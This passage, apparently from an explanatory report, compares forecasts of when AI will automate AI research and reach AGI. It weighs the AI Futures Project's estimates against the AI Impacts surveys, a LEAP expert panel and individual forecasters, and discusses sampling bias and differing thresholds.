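Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then tried several ways of extending recent trends, and the results for the first threshold ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on data about the same company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. If critics are right that computing power or a one-off change in training explains much of Anthropic's speed-up, many of these estimates would move later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though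 they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

Forecasters can't avoid this kind of judgement by relying on a standard measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they stopped depending on time horizons alone because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because people disagree about how the trend will bend. The three forecasters now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate from that.

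These forecasters may be right, but they are not a representative sample, so a tally of their views would be weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The AI Futures Project consists of people who took the possibility of AGI in the 2020s seriously enough to work on it full time, and its forecasters share a model and discuss their forecasts with one another. Patel spends much of his time interviewing AI researchers. He says progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind, and mathematics is the field where AI has advanced most dramatically and where a computer can check the answers. People who change their minds are also more newsworthy than people who don't.

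### What the forecasters share

Forecasters have mostly revised toward earlier dates or greater impact. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys moved their HLMI forecasts earlier after 2022, and the late-2026 forecasters did the same for their own thresholds after that year's results. LEAP's panelists rate AI's likely impact by 2040 slightly higher than they did in the summer of 2025, with superforecasters moving about twice as far as experts. Erdil may have moved too, since Epoch described him as arguing for "multi-decade" timelines and 2040 is only 14 years away.

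*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly expected AI to get better at coding, then mathematics, then AI development, until it could develop AI on its own instead of only assisting. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about when it would happen and what would follow.

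The second disagreement is large enough that people who agree on the date of the first threshold could be decades apart on the next. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks AI could go from replacing the best AI researchers to beating top experts at nearly everything within months.

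The forecast dates differ partly because they refer to different thresholds. A forecast of 2027 for automating AI research doesn't contradict one of 2050 for a panel's agreement that AI can do nearly all office work. But the AI Futures Project's second threshold is close to the panel's definition of AGI, so these forecasts do disagree. The project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance of crossing that threshold before 2028, while the panel's median answers imply about 20 per cent by 2039. The need for panelists to agree can explain at most a few years of this gap.

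The panel answered in the spring, before the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic, so its members may think differently now. Erdil had seen all three when, in late November, he gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would be better than any human expert within about two years. His threshold differs slightly from the project's.
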